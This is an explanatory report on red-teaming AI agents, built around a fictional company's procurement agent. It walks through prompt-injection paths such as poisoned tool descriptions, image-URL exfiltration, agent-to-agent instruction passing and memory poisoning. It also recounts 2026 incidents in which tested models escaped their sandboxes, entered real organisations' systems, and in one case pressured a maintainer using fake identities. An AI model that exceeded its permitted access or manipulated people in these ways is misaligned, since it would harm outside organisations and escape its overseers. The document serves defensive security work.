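Meanwhile, the agent has sent the victim's token to the attacker. In the demonstration against an ordinary employee, the attacker could use this token to read, change and send the employee's mail and to edit their OneNote notes. The employee was not told of the transfer. The company's record of the employee's web traffic would not show a connection to the attacker either, because the token travelled from Microsoft's servers.

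The usual advice to check the web address doesn't help here, because the addresses belong to Microsoft. The list of permissions is also accurate, but it doesn't show who will receive the token or what they will do with it.

Datadog's researchers carried out the demonstration themselves and report no victims. They say two groups were still at risk in October 2025. Ordinary employees were at risk if the attacker already controlled a colleague's account and could register an application inside the company. Administrators who manage applications were at risk because they can consent to any of the permissions involved, even for an outside application, and consent policies don't restrict them.

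In July 2025, Microsoft changed its default settings so that ordinary users could no longer grant access to shared files and sites. It then announced that in late October it would also restrict the permissions for mail, chat and calendars, but not those for OneNote. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft confirmed the technique was social engineering and said it would work on addressing it.

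Datadog Security Labs recommends a stricter consent policy than Microsoft's default. It also advises companies to stop ordinary employees from registering applications and to monitor new consents. At Aldermoor, the clerk should not be able to connect the purchasing mailbox to a new agent without going through the IT department. IT administrators need a separate warning, because the policy won't stop them from making the same mistake.

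### Why the prompt doesn't match the action

Consent fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them, caused by too many approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

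People who review an agent's finished work may also become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But they may have learned that the agents' work was usually good, and the increase doesn't show that they let more bad code through.

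Even an attentive person can learn little from some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted without a prompt, for instance because the user had switched prompts off. In 31 (some reports fell into both groups), the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show just one line with a raw command, and a few ask only whether to allow "this action".

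A summary in ordinary language is easier to read, but it can mislead if the agent writes it. Suppose a fraudster claims by email that a valve supplier has changed banks, and Aldermoor's agent accepts this. The approval prompt will then give a reason like "supplier's new account", and the clerk will read the fraudster's claim as a statement from the company's own software. Microsoft calls this "description laundering".

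Other harmful outcomes come from a series of steps that each look acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is harmful only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier, so the user could read the whole final prompt and still miss the problem.

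### What the user studies measured

Four studies put deceptive or unwanted requests in front of people under controlled conditions.

| Study | Participants | What they faced | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers, 960 decisions | Six harmful and six harmless requests each | Approved 55.0% of harmful requests with a conventional prompt |
| Yan | 113 people from outside the software industry | 18 actions, 7 of them beyond the assigned task | Approved 40.3% of those 7 when asked about every action |
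| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command during a coding session | 13.6% caught it |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people recruited online | Three tasks each with a compromised agent | 8.6% noticed something odd after a one-time notice, 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them |

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues, who refused 45% of harmful requests with the plainest prompt. One likely reason is that half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them reason to look closely. The testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to ordinary work. However, they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose.

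Anthropic's study also gives direct evidence of fatigue. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could be because people who click quickly also get through more prompts. Anthropic ran the comparison to support its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so an independent replication would be valuable.

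*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better with fewer approval prompts. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The first group had to approve each action. For the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

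The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action individually. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task. That percentage leaves out actions that a "never" rule had already blocked, so the people answering these prompts may have been the more permissive ones. The 60% is a share of all unwanted actions, including the blocked ones.

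Yan did not simulate an attacker. The agent went beyond its task in apparently helpful ways, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The study also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment. The study is still a useful warning against trying to fix consent fatigue just by asking users less often, because a rule requiring the agent to ask leaves the decision for later.

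### Trust in the agent's manner

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied what people notice when an attacker has compromised the agent helping them. The nine tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants a neutral question about whether anything had seemed unusual. The headline figures of 8.6% and 25.0% therefore measure whether people noticed something unusual, and someone who noticed nothing might still have refused a payment. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

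Participants said they concentrated on the task, checked the first few results and trusted the rest. Only 24% noticed the one-time warning. The stronger warnings seem to have helped most where the answer was easy to check. With the interrupting alert, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web-search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the trip-planning task, where a poisoned tool description had inflated a competitor's price. These percentages are rough because few people saw each task with the alert. The study's text and tables also give different numbers for how many participants received each kind of warning.

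Many participants who missed the attack said the warnings had increased their trust in the agent, because they took them as signs of a well-made system. Li and colleagues also report that technical experts noticed attacks less often than other participants did, but the gap was small with the one-time notice, when 6.8% of experts and 9.6% of the others noticed. This is weak evidence that expertise makes people more vulnerable, but it also gives no reason to expect an IT specialist to do better than a clerk.

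OWASP's list of leading risks for agents includes such failures as a category called Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. OWASP (2025) describes confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions, and says early users have already experienced the listed risks. Auth0, which sells login software, describes the category as using an agent's human-like qualities and persuasiveness to manipulate people. Neither description shows how common such cases are.

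There is strong evidence that AI systems can persuade people in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities. In these experiments, AI shifted opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

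The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade anyone to install a tool, grant access to an account or approve an agent's action. Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. A one-line reason in Aldermoor's approval prompt can convey little information. An agent that can discuss the payment with the clerk beforehand can supply much more, so testing the prompt alone might miss some of the risk.

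### Testing approval with simulated requests

Anthropic's study shows how to test people without putting any system at risk. The company that ran the sessions replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. The underlying program did not change, so approving the prompt never ran the command. The participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Aldermoor's red team could do much the same with a copy of the agent and a dummy finance system. A few purchasing employees would work through a morning's payments, nearly all of them ordinary. One false payment might carry the canary account number, and another might have the right number but pay for goods nobody ordered. If the team changes one thing at a time, it can tell which kinds of error people miss. It should also vary when the false payment appears, since a clerk may read the fifth prompt more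 carefully than the fiftieth.

The team records every approval, refusal and question to a colleague, and how long each decision took. It counts refusals of genuine payments as errors, because otherwise a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score, and so would a prompt that frightens people into doing so. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, approval of harmless requests fell slightly, from 91.7% with the plainest prompt to 85.8% with the most informative one. After the session, the team asks in neutral terms whether anything seemed unusual, which helps separate people who spotted the fraud from those who refused for another reason.

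The simulation can give Aldermoor a rough miss rate, while the three live emails on the scope sheet test whether a false payment can get through the real mailbox, agent and clerk. Employees who know they are in an exercise may take more care than usual, so the simulated miss rate may be too low. How far the team may mislead a clerk in the live test should be settled before it starts.

The other two kinds of authorisation need separate tests. The team can test installation by offering a harmless tool in the company's private catalogue and seeing who approves it and what they check. It can test account access by registering an application that requests a minor permission. The application records who consents but never uses the access, and the IT department withdraws each grant at once. Administrators are worth testing separately because they can grant the most access.

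Simulations may also work as training. In the study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of the participants who received the stronger warnings and noticed a problem said they would be more cautious in future. However, they said this straight after the experiment, and nobody checked their behaviour months later.

### Is approval a security boundary?

Security specialists disagree about what an approval prompt is for. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a commentary for practitioners from Resilient Cyber, argues that human approval isn't working as a meaningful safety control. It cites Anthropic's earlier figure that users approved 93% of prompts. On this view, an employee's approval mainly records who will take the blame if the action causes harm.

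Others still rely on the user. The Model Context Protocol's principles of November 2025 require the user's explicit consent to all operations, and Li and colleagues argue that the user often becomes the last line of defence because no technical safeguard is fully reliable. Anthropic takes a middle position. In August 2026, it made automated review the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

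A security boundary should stop a forbidden action even when nobody is paying attention. User approval does not do this reliably. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved 24.2% of harmful requests even with the most informative prompt. They refused about three quarters, so approval can be a worthwhile extra check, but its value depends on what other safeguards are in place. In Anthropic's study, manual review, at least as the testers did it, would have added very little to automated review, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed.

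Whether a reviewer catches the deception probably depends most on whether they have information that the attacker didn't supply. A clerk can catch a false bank account if they can see the one Aldermoor has paid for five years, but not if they can see only what the agent wrote, however carefully they read it.

Keeping a record is also a legitimate reason to ask for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, finds that users want to be able to undo an agent's actions and work out afterwards what happened. An approval record helps them work out what happened if it includes the prompt as the clerk saw it. Without the prompt, the clerk may be blamed for missing a fraud they had no way to spot. Aldermoor should treat the clerk as a check with a known failure rate, and have the payments server enforce the limits that must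 hold every time.

### Designing a better approval prompt

Microsoft recommends generating a prompt's text from the actual tool call, not from the agent's description of it. Aldermoor's payments server could take the payee, account number and amount from the transfer it is about to prepare, and add a fact from the finance records, such as that Aldermoor has never paid this account before. The prompt can still include the agent's reason, as long as it labels the reason as the agent's. The approval should apply only to the values on the screen, so the server has to ask again if any of them changes after the click.

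A payment is fairly easy to describe, but many other tool calls are not. Yan built a program that uses a model to label tools by what they do, such as spending, sending or deleting, based on each tool's name, description and input schema. In a simulation, "never" rules based on these labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Simpler methods, such as matching keywords or sorting tools into read, write and administrator access, agreed less well with human labels. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, and a malicious server could presumably supply one that gets its tool a harmless label. Aldermoor has few enough tools for the IT department to label them by hand.

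Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, each of which gave the reviewer more help than the last.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact inputs | 43.3% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact inputs, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
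| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last design connects the same facts, for example by stating that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. Its adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, as the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each design. The statements were also correct by design, whereas a real system would have to work them out. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring program detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no statement about the violations it missed.

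Microsoft also advises splitting compound actions before asking for approval. If the agent proposes twelve payments, one of them to an unfamiliar account, the clerk should decide on that one separately. The payments server could group the other eleven into one request that shows their total. Twelve separate prompts would add to the clerk's fatigue and could hide a harmful total, such as many small payments to the same fraudster.

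Stricter approval makes most sense for actions that are irreversible or could do a lot of damage. At Aldermoor, searching the contract archive needs no prompt, and a payment to a familiar account needs one click. A first payment to a new account might require approval from a second employee, who phones the supplier on a number already in the company's files. Ordinary code should decide which level of approval applies, because if the model decides, text in a supplier's email may influence that decision too.

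The remaining remedy is to ask users for approval less often and have something else decide the cases they no longer see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, published in May 2026, found only one type of design claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, in which software screens each action by risk and asks the user only about the risky ones. The survey found this design only in research, although Anthropic's automated review now works in a similar way. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's reviewer missed 12% of deliberately hostile actions at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

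Aldermoor pays most of its suppliers at accounts it has used for years, so it could get much of the same benefit from a simple rule that only new or changed accounts trigger the strict prompt. The clerk might then see the prompt a few times a month and have time to make the phone call. A sudden run of these prompts would be a reason to stop the agent and check the mailbox.

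## How do separate weaknesses join into one attack path?

A strict prompt for new accounts helps protect Aldermoor's payments, but the agent can also do harm without preparing a payment. Suppose separate tests find that the agent sometimes follows instructions in a tool's description, that its service account can search every contract, and that the currency tool accepts any text although it needs only an amount and two currencies. A tester who rated these findings one at a time might call them all minor, because searching contracts is part of the agent's job and a converter that accepts too much text looks like untidy programming.

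Together, these weaknesses let the converter's developer steal Aldermoor's supplier prices. The developer writes a tool description that leads the agent to look up the prices and include them in its next request for an exchange rate. The prices leave the company in an ordinary tool call, which the clerk isn't asked to approve because Aldermoor requires approval only for payments.

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's starting position to a harmful outcome. To find one, a tester has to trace what each part of the system passes to the next. A list of findings sorted by severity doesn't show these connections.

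### The lethal trifecta

The best-known shortcut for spotting this kind of leak is to check whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent with all three.

A mail tool gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Testers can easily overlook how data gets out, because the agent doesn't need a tool for sending messages. Data can leave in a request to a web service, in the address of an image that the host loads, or in a link that the user clicks. Aldermoor's mail tool can only search and read, so a tester who looked only for a "send" function would miss the currency tool, which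 can also send data out.

Willison argues that MCP makes the combination more likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A single server can also supply all three capabilities. GitHub's official server could read public issues, which an attacker can file, read private repositories, and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). When researchers reported such attacks on finished products, the vendors usually blocked the route through which data could leave, but a company that assembles its own set of tools has to find those routes itself.

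The trifecta is a good warning sign but a weaker test of safety, because it only covers data theft. A false payment harms Aldermoor even if no private data leaves. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which summarises a white paper by the security company Noma, describes another exception, DockerDash. This attack needed only untrusted input and the ability to run code. The attacker hid instructions in the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged program. When Docker's AI assistant inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

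The trifecta also doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of malicious tools, attacks almost never worked on some models, so "easily" is too strong for them. Willison would probably not be reassured. He points out that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would be considered a failure in web security, and that attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

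### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to cover harmful actions. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

| Property | At Aldermoor | One way to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: processes untrustworthy inputs | Supplier mail, archived documents, the currency tool's description | Let the agent read only text from vetted sources |
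| B: has access to sensitive systems or private data | Contracts and the finance system | Give mail to a separate agent that has no access to either |
| C: changes state or communicates externally | Payments, memory, calls to the currency server | Allow only fixed recipients, or have a person check each action |

An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. Meta requires a person's approval or some other reliable check. Aldermoor's agent has all three. The clerk checks its payments, but nobody checks what it writes to memory or sends to the currency server, so Aldermoor breaks the rule on two of its three outgoing routes.

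An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems. It then gains that access, loses the ability to communicate, and cannot switch back. Hostile text from the first stage may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

The rule's obvious weak point is its claim that two properties are acceptable. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram from Meta that labels every pair "Safe". Yet an agent with B and C can make a disastrous mistake without any hostile input. Help Net Security cites Replit's programming agent, which deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An agent with A and C can't leak private data, but it could still send spam. Meta's text claims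 less than the diagram. It excludes mistakes, spam and excessive privileges from the rule's scope, and says that designs that follow the rule can still fail, for instance when a user blindly confirms a warning.

Aldermoor has two further problems. Vetting senders removes property A only if nobody breaks into a vetted supplier's mailbox. The rule also applies to each session separately, but an agent with memory can read a hostile email on Monday and act on its own note about it on Thursday. The Thursday session has a fresh context and no outside mail, but a tester should still count it as having property A.

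Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough", and recommends mapping the data sources, agents, models, stored knowledge and tools in the whole workflow as nodes. Both shortcuts show whether a dangerous combination exists, and the map helps testers find where it is and what would break it.

### Counting risky combinations

Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills, the packages of written instructions that extend an agent, for eight kinds of risky capability. Of the servers that can communicate externally, half also take in untrusted input and have access to sensitive data, according to Help Net Security. This figure describes what the tools could do, and an attacker would still have to get a model to misuse them.

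The count may be too low for a whole agent, because Noma looked for the combination within one toolset. Aldermoor's combination is spread over the mail, contract and currency servers, none of which has all three capabilities. SC Media's *Researchers uncover AI identity merge vulnerability* reports that another company, Pynt, found that risk rises to 92% with ten servers, but it doesn't explain what "risk" means or how Pynt calculated it. An increase is plausible, since every added server can combine with all the others, but the 92% figure is unusable without the method.

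### How a tester draws the graph

An attack graph shows the parts of a system as points and the ways one part can influence another as arrows. The tester can draw most of the arrows from the inventory made for the scope. For Aldermoor, a few of the arrows would look like this:

| From | To | Why the arrow exists | What would cut it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's email | Agent's context | The mail tool returns the full text | Extracting only the invoice fields |
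| Currency tool's description | Agent's context | The host loads it in every session | Replacing it with Aldermoor's own text |
| Agent's context | Memory | The agent keeps notes on suppliers | Letting only staff change bank details |
| Memory | A later session's context | The host adds old notes | Starting with empty memory |
| Contract archive | Agent's context | The service account can search everything | Access to one supplier's contracts at a time |
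| Agent's context | Currency server | The tool accepts free text | Allowing only an amount and two currency codes |
| Agent's context | Approval prompt | The agent writes the reason | Taking the text from the finance system |
| Approval prompt | Bank | The clerk's click releases the payment | Rejecting unknown accounts in the payments server |

The tester then follows the arrows forward from the supplier's email, through the context, to memory, the prompt and the bank. The tester also works backward from "supplier prices leave the company", asking which parts can send data out, finding the currency server, and then looking for ways to get prices into the calls it receives. The backward search is more likely to find parts that can send data out but that nobody thinks of that way.

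Credentials need their own points on the graph because an agent signed in to two systems connects them, even when a network diagram would show no link between them. SC Media describes research by Lasso Security on browser agents, in which instructions in a harmless-looking support ticket could expose information from Gmail, GitHub and other services.

A route on the graph is only a hypothesis. Some steps need two things at once. For example, the agent can leak prices only if the prices and the attacker's instruction are in its context when it calls the currency tool. A model may also refuse, or lose track of a long plan. The tester therefore marks each arrow as confirmed, suspected or blocked, and first tries the routes with the fewest doubtful arrows.

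The graph also helps Aldermoor choose repairs. Restricting the currency tool's input would close that exit whether the instruction came from the tool's description or a supplier's email. Aldermoor would have to enforce the restriction in its own host, because the attacker may control the server.

### A poisoned sales lead

In the ForcedLeak case, the attacker started with a public web form. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, lets companies put a form on their website that turns each enquiry into a record for the sales staff. Help Net Security reports that the attacker placed malicious instructions in such a record. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent, to process the enquiry, the agent treated the instructions as legitimate and searched sensitive records.

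The attack sent the data out in the web address of an image. A request for an image sends its address, including any information in it, to whoever runs the site. Salesforce restricted which sites its pages could contact, but the attacker's domain was still on the approved list.

The form had to accept text from strangers, the agent's job was to read enquiries, and an outdated entry on an approved list seems like a minor maintenance issue. A reviewer who looked only at the form, or only at the list, would have had little reason for concern. Aldermoor's equivalent of the sales record is a supplier's document in the contract archive, which looks like company data although an outsider wrote it.

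### A bug report read by a coding agent

Coding agents often read bug reports, some of which are written by strangers. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security describes an attack that began with a tidy bug report in a pull request. The agent took commands from the report, the surrounding software approved them because they looked safe, and the agent then posted the output in the public discussion. Meged tested the method on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using the vendors' default or recommended configurations, and Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets.

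Meged says that prompt injection only delivered the attack and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the software's decisions combined. Approving a harmless-looking command and publishing the result were each reasonable, but nobody had checked whether an approved command's output was fit to publish.

Each time Anthropic repaired a flaw he reported, he found another route. In the last round, he recovered secrets without an outbound connection to his own machine, without writing anything and without leaving a log entry. This is a strong reason to test the complete path again after each fix, because a repair can close one route to the harm and leave another open.

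The other two vendors' tools had different weaknesses. Google's Gemini CLI didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Google included the finding in an advisory with the highest possible severity score, 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, one stage of a job could write files that the next stage accepted as trusted. Meged's company sells automated penetration testing, so he has a commercial interest in such stories, but Anthropic's bounties and Google's advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real.

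### An instruction passed between agents

Using several agents adds more arrows to the graph. In October 2026, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reported that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had demonstrated attacks on systems linked to Google, JPMorgan Chase and the French and American governments, among others. One agent reads a malicious instruction and passes it to a second as an ordinary task. The second agent treats the first as trusted and carries out a request that it might have refused from an unknown source. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) adds that such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be working as designed.

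Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the attacker enters through one communication protocol and reaches something available only through another. His working draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, listed under his first name as Syed (2026), describes the steps. An injected instruction makes an agent call a tool that reaches an internal service. The agent then delegates work to a second agent through A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and the second agent inherits the first one's trust. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service in the first one's name. The attack can also run the other way, as in a scenario from the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), where an attacker impersonates an agent to gain access to tools.

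Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec replied that this is essentially a kind of prompt injection. He seems right about the mechanism, since every agent in the chain obeys text it should not. The new name is still a useful reminder to test the handover between agents. A company that checks how its mail agent handles messages from strangers might never check how its finance agent handles messages from the mail agent.

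Public evidence is stronger for individual weaknesses than for complete attack paths. The most serious flaw in the press reports was in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) appears to describe the same flaw and rates its severity 8.0 out of 10. The software followed redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker working through one agent could use a crafted input to send the software's requests to internal systems. A flaw at Rapid7, a security company, scored only 2.7. Syed states that the scanner described in the draft ran only against purpose-built test servers, and leaves movement between protocols for further analysis.

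Laboratory work gives better evidence that instructions can spread from agent to agent. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports experiments by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, in which each agent had its own sandbox but kept certain files between sessions. The host added these files to the agent's standing instructions. When malicious text spread through one of these files, it infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with about 17% through ordinary working files. A one-paragraph warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. The researchers tried more than 150 attack variants against one model with this warning, and none infected more than one agent in the chain.

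### Chains that need no click

ForcedLeak needed no approval after the employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. Similarly, some of the Microsoft red team's attack chains needed no click after somebody had started the agent. Those attacks began with outside input and led to outcomes such as data theft or access to further systems.

A "no click" attack may still need a user to make an ordinary request, such as the clerk at Aldermoor asking for a summary of the morning's mail. If the IT department scheduled that summary for 7 a.m. every day, the attacker wouldn't need the clerk to ask.

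To detect such a chain, a program has to analyse the full session, which most of the systems that Microsoft tested could not do. In the currency example, a contract search and a converter call are each normal, but it is abnormal for a contract search to be followed by a converter call with 300 characters of text. A program that judges each call separately won't detect that sequence.

### Putting numbers on a path

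Aldermoor can compare routes by estimating the chance of each step. In an example with invented figures, the agent reads a planted invoice with a probability of 0.5, follows it and prepares the false payment with a probability of 0.1, and the clerk approves the payment with a probability of 0.6. The chance that the whole attack works is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3% per attempt.

| Step | Invented chance | Whole path if this step always succeeds |
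| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent reads the invoice | 0.5 | 6% |
| The agent follows it | 0.1 | 30% |
| The clerk approves | 0.6 | 5% |

If Aldermoor makes any one of these steps impossible, this attack path can't succeed. For example, if the agent never reads supplier mail, the planted invoice can't influence it, whatever the clerk's habits. Halving the chance of any step halves the chance of the whole attack to 1.5%, so Aldermoor might as well start with the cheapest improvement. The last column shows how much the company depends on each safeguard. Losing the clerk's review would raise the risk from 3% to 5%, while a model update that made the agent follow every planted invoice would raise it to 30%.

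Closing one path leaves the others open. Suppose a poisoned currency description leads to a false payment in a hypothetical 1% of attempts. That rate stays at 1% after Aldermoor closes the mailbox path. Having the payments server block payments to unknown accounts would stop both attacks.

The multiplication is correct only if each number is the success rate for a step after the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.6 has to be the clerk's approval rate for false payments that this agent prepared after reading this kind of invoice. If Aldermoor measured it with false payments that the red team typed in by hand, multiplying assumes the steps are independent, meaning success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

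The agent's and the clerk's decisions probably aren't independent, because the same email influences both the agent and the payment reason that the clerk reads. Suppose half the planted invoices are convincing and half are clumsy, and the agent reads half of each kind. It follows 18% of the convincing ones it reads, and the clerk approves 90% of the resulting payments. For the clumsy ones, the figures are 2% and 30%. Multiplying the simple averages would give 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3%. But the convincing invoices succeed 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.9 = 8.1% of the time and the clumsy ones 0.3%, so the overall success rate is 4.2%. A fraudster could raise that to 8.1% by sending only convincing invoices.

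Dependence can also lower the risk. Blunt commands might work well on the agent but produce a strange reason in the prompt that makes the clerk suspicious. Aldermoor can't tell which effect is larger without testing the whole path.

The experiments with spreading instructions show how far off such a calculation can be. In a separate test, the researchers passed four malicious texts along a chain of 20 handovers, and all four survived to the end. If a text had an independent 55% chance of surviving each handover, it would survive all 20 about once in 156,000 tries. The comparison is rough because the 55% came from other runs. But Xakep also reports that some texts changed along the way and, by the end, infected new agents more successfully than the originals had.

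Aldermoor's red team should therefore run the whole path as well as its parts. In the simulation, it should show the clerks the prompts that the deceived agent actually produced. The separate estimates still help the team decide which path to try first and find where an attempt failed.

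## How is the exercise kept from harming staff and outsiders?

To test a whole attack path on the live system, Aldermoor's red team has to send a deceptive email to a working mailbox, let the agent act on it, and see whether a real clerk releases the money. Any of these steps could have effects the team didn't plan. For example, the agent might store false bank details for a genuine supplier and use them a month later, or the clerk's manager might punish the clerk for a mistake the team caused. The rules of engagement limit an exercise by stating in writing whom and what the team may test, how, and when it must stop.

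A conventional red team avoids harming staff and outsiders mainly by controlling what its own people do. That isn't enough when the test involves an AI agent, because the agent may do things that no tester chose.

### When tests lost their boundaries in 2026

In 2026, models from four companies got into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability that should have stayed inside a simulation. In these tests, a tester gives the model a fictional target and asks it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, usually with some of the model's normal safeguards switched off to show its full ability.

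Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environment, built by the contractor Irregular, was connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had detected anything.

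One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this little-known site. The same name clash contributed to a case that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. A US senator's letter (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) cites Meta's disclosure of 5 August that its model had entered one outside organisation's systems. Fortune (2026) likewise traces that case to internet access that Irregular left open by mistake. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

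Irregular says the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents". A critic quoted by The Record replies that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. Irregular's description may fit the cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google. But Anthropic's three incidents each came from a different scenario, so fixing one scenario would not have prevented them all.

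The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told them how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, an error in the task also led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed.

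| Test | Fault in the set-up | Reported result | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, at Irregular | Open connection, a prompt that denied it, one name clash | Four incidents, including one found later | No internet by default, checks before each evaluation, written scope, live monitoring |
| OpenAI's models, at Irregular | Open connection, name clash | One real website entered | Irregular added safeguards, and OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside tests |
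| Meta's model, at Irregular | Open connection | One organisation entered | Irregular cut off internet access |
| Google's model, at Irregular | Open connection, name clash | Three companies entered | Google and Irregular changed the testing process |
| Several models, at UK AISI | Deliberate access without rules for its use, some faulty tasks | 19 actions in 10 runs | Tighter network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks can be solved |

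Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests. But Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time. AISI's rule seems better, since some tests need more realism than others.

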